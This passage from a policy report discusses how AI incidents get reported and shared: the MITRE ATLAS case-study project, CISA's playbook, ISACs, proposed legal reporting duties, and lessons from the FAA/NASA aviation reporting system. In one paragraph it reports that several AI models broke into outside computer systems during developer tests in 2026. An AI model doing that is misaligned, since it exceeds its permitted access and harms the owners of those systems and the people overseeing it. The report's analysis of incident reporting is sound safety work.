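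Several large deployers of AI took part in the project in 2024, including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Standard Chartered and the hospital company HCA Healthcare. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing center, also took part. *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) reports that MITRE planned to speed up the sharing of anonymized incidents the next year. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the project had added more than 20 case studies and 45 attack techniques to MITRE's public guide to attacks on AI. The project had also helped produce a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident and written software that lets a company practice attacks on its own chatbot.

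A security team could use all of this, and the practice attacks might also spread red-teaming. But the case studies can come from researchers or published accounts as well as from deployers. The four deployers named above were still contributing in 2026, joined by Lloyds Banking Group and National Australia Bank. FS-ISAC is not on the 2026 list of contributors, though its members could take part directly. All six deployers are large organizations with their own security teams, so their involvement is weak evidence about whether a small clinic would send in a report.

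The government's own center has taken longer. The Action Plan assigned it jointly to the White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and a Commerce Department center that works on AI standards, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In February 2026, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In the meantime, companies that already work with the agency can use a playbook that CISA (2025) published in January 2025. It explains how partners can voluntarily share AI security incidents, what protections apply and what the agency will do with the information.

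IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using the existing centers. IT-ISAC is one of them and has an interest in the outcome, but its case is reasonable. A bank's security staff already know the people at FS-ISAC and have some idea of how it treats confidential information. A new center would have to earn that trust and would start with no reports. However, a bank and a hospital may use the same model, and neither would hear about the other's problem if each reported only to its own industry's center. Existing centers could solve this by passing anonymous AI reports to one another.

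State and local governments also have a center, the Multi-State ISAC. A city's security office would be a natural place to report an attack that made a chatbot reveal personal data, but it might be less interested in a chatbot that gets the rules wrong. All of these centers developed to deal with security threats, and many of the AI failures that deployers worry about involve no attacker. The blinded safety reports that hospitals can file are better suited to such failures.

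### Warnings after the security incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. The disclosures were relevant to deployers because many use products built on models from the same developers. A useful warning might have included a list of products that could run commands or reach the internet, and instructions for restricting that access.

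It is unclear whether any network of deployers sent its members such a warning, or whether members changed anything because of one. Warnings like this usually go out by private email or in members-only calls, so outsiders could easily miss them.

The public responses came mainly from governments and technology companies. In July, the White House announced that AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about cybersecurity vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* says the purpose is to use AI to find and patch them. This work could help a hospital fix its software, but it is different from collecting reports of failures in the AI the hospital uses.

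The White House also has an AI task force that will try to work with the operators of critical infrastructure. CISA, the agency that published the playbook for reporting AI incidents, has been absent from the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports experts' warnings that the group could struggle without CISA. A deployer that followed the playbook would therefore be reporting to an agency that isn't part of the government's most prominent project on AI security.

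In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published an open letter that warned of AI-powered attacks and called for a "global surge" in AI-powered cyber defense (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Some of the signers sell AI, and they were responding to a danger from AI by urging organizations to use more of it. Their advice may well be sound, since defenders who use AI can find flaws faster. But a deployer that followed it might buy a new security tool without checking what its existing AI products can access.

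A network could check whether its warnings work by sending members a short questionnaire a month after a warning. It would need to ask when they first heard of the problem, from whom, what they checked and what they changed. Because the incidents were widely reported, a network that left out the first two questions might credit its warnings with precautions that members had taken after reading the news.

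### Legal duties and candor

Governments can also require organizations to report incidents. McGregor notes that the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to the authorities, but only of the most serious or safety-critical incidents. According to McGregor, nobody has yet built the systems to collect, analyze and distribute such reports on a large scale. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define many kinds of AI incident and create a path toward federal reporting, starting with voluntary reports.

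A duty to report incidents works by penalizing organizations that hide them. Suppose the city in the worked example would pay a fine of 200 if the authorities discovered that it had hidden an incident. If they discovered one in four hidden incidents, hiding one would cost the city 50 on average. A report would cost only 40, so the city would report. If they discovered only one in ten, hiding an incident would cost 20 on average, and the city would keep quiet. A duty is therefore likely to work much better for failures that outsiders can see, such as hundreds of wrongly refused benefit claims, than for an error that a clerk caught in time.

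The main argument against requiring reports is that people will write as little as they can. If a vague report cost 10 and satisfied the authorities, the city would have no reason to spend 40 on a candid one that helped other cities. Drawing on his experience in aviation, Reynard argued that mandatory systems might collect more reports, but that the reports could be superficial because people would worry about how the authorities would use them. By contrast, people admitted to human errors in more than 70 percent of the reports his system received. Mermoud and colleagues cite reviews that found that people were still reluctant to share security information after sharing became mandatory, and that some gamed the rules.

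Langhorne Bond, who headed the FAA in 1979, opposed the waiver and tried to abolish it. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to abandon 116 because of the waiver. Bond said at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. He also claimed the FAA already knew about most of the problems the system identified.

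Pilots' and controllers' groups replied that such abuses were rare and that the information was worth more than the lost penalties. Eisenbraun reports that Congressman John Burton examined the FAA's figures and found that about 28 percent of the abandoned cases failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. In another 40 percent, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

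The two sides compromised. Until then, a single report had protected everyone involved in an incident, so a copilot could rely on the captain to file one. From July 1979, the waiver covered only people who could prove they had filed a report themselves, which gave each crew member a reason to file one. The FAA could also continue its investigation and record a violation.

The system had been receiving more than 5,000 reports a year before the change, and it received 106,087 in 2023. The new terms may explain little of the increase, because air traffic grew a great deal over those decades and filing a report became easier. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the fear that any loss of immunity would stop pilots from reporting. The FAA had kept the promise not to use the reports themselves against people, which Reynard considered the essential protection.

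American aviation also doesn't rely on candor when the harm is serious. NASA passes any report of an accident to the National Transportation Safety Board, and any report of a crime to the Justice Department, with the author's name attached. A similar division could suit AI. A hospital would have to tell the authorities when a faulty model injured a patient, but could report a near miss in confidence to a body that couldn't punish it.

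McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, because they have collected such information for decades and companies object less to sharing it. This is probably the easiest way to get a law passed, but the law would not cover the benefits chatbot in the worked example, because nobody attacked it.

Legal duties could also make voluntary reporting more attractive. Pilots report their mistakes to NASA partly because doing so can spare them a license suspension by the FAA. Most cities face no comparable penalty for running an AI system badly, so they have no penalty to avoid by reporting to a network. If a state began to fine agencies for AI failures, it could reduce the fine for those that had promptly reported the problem to their peers.
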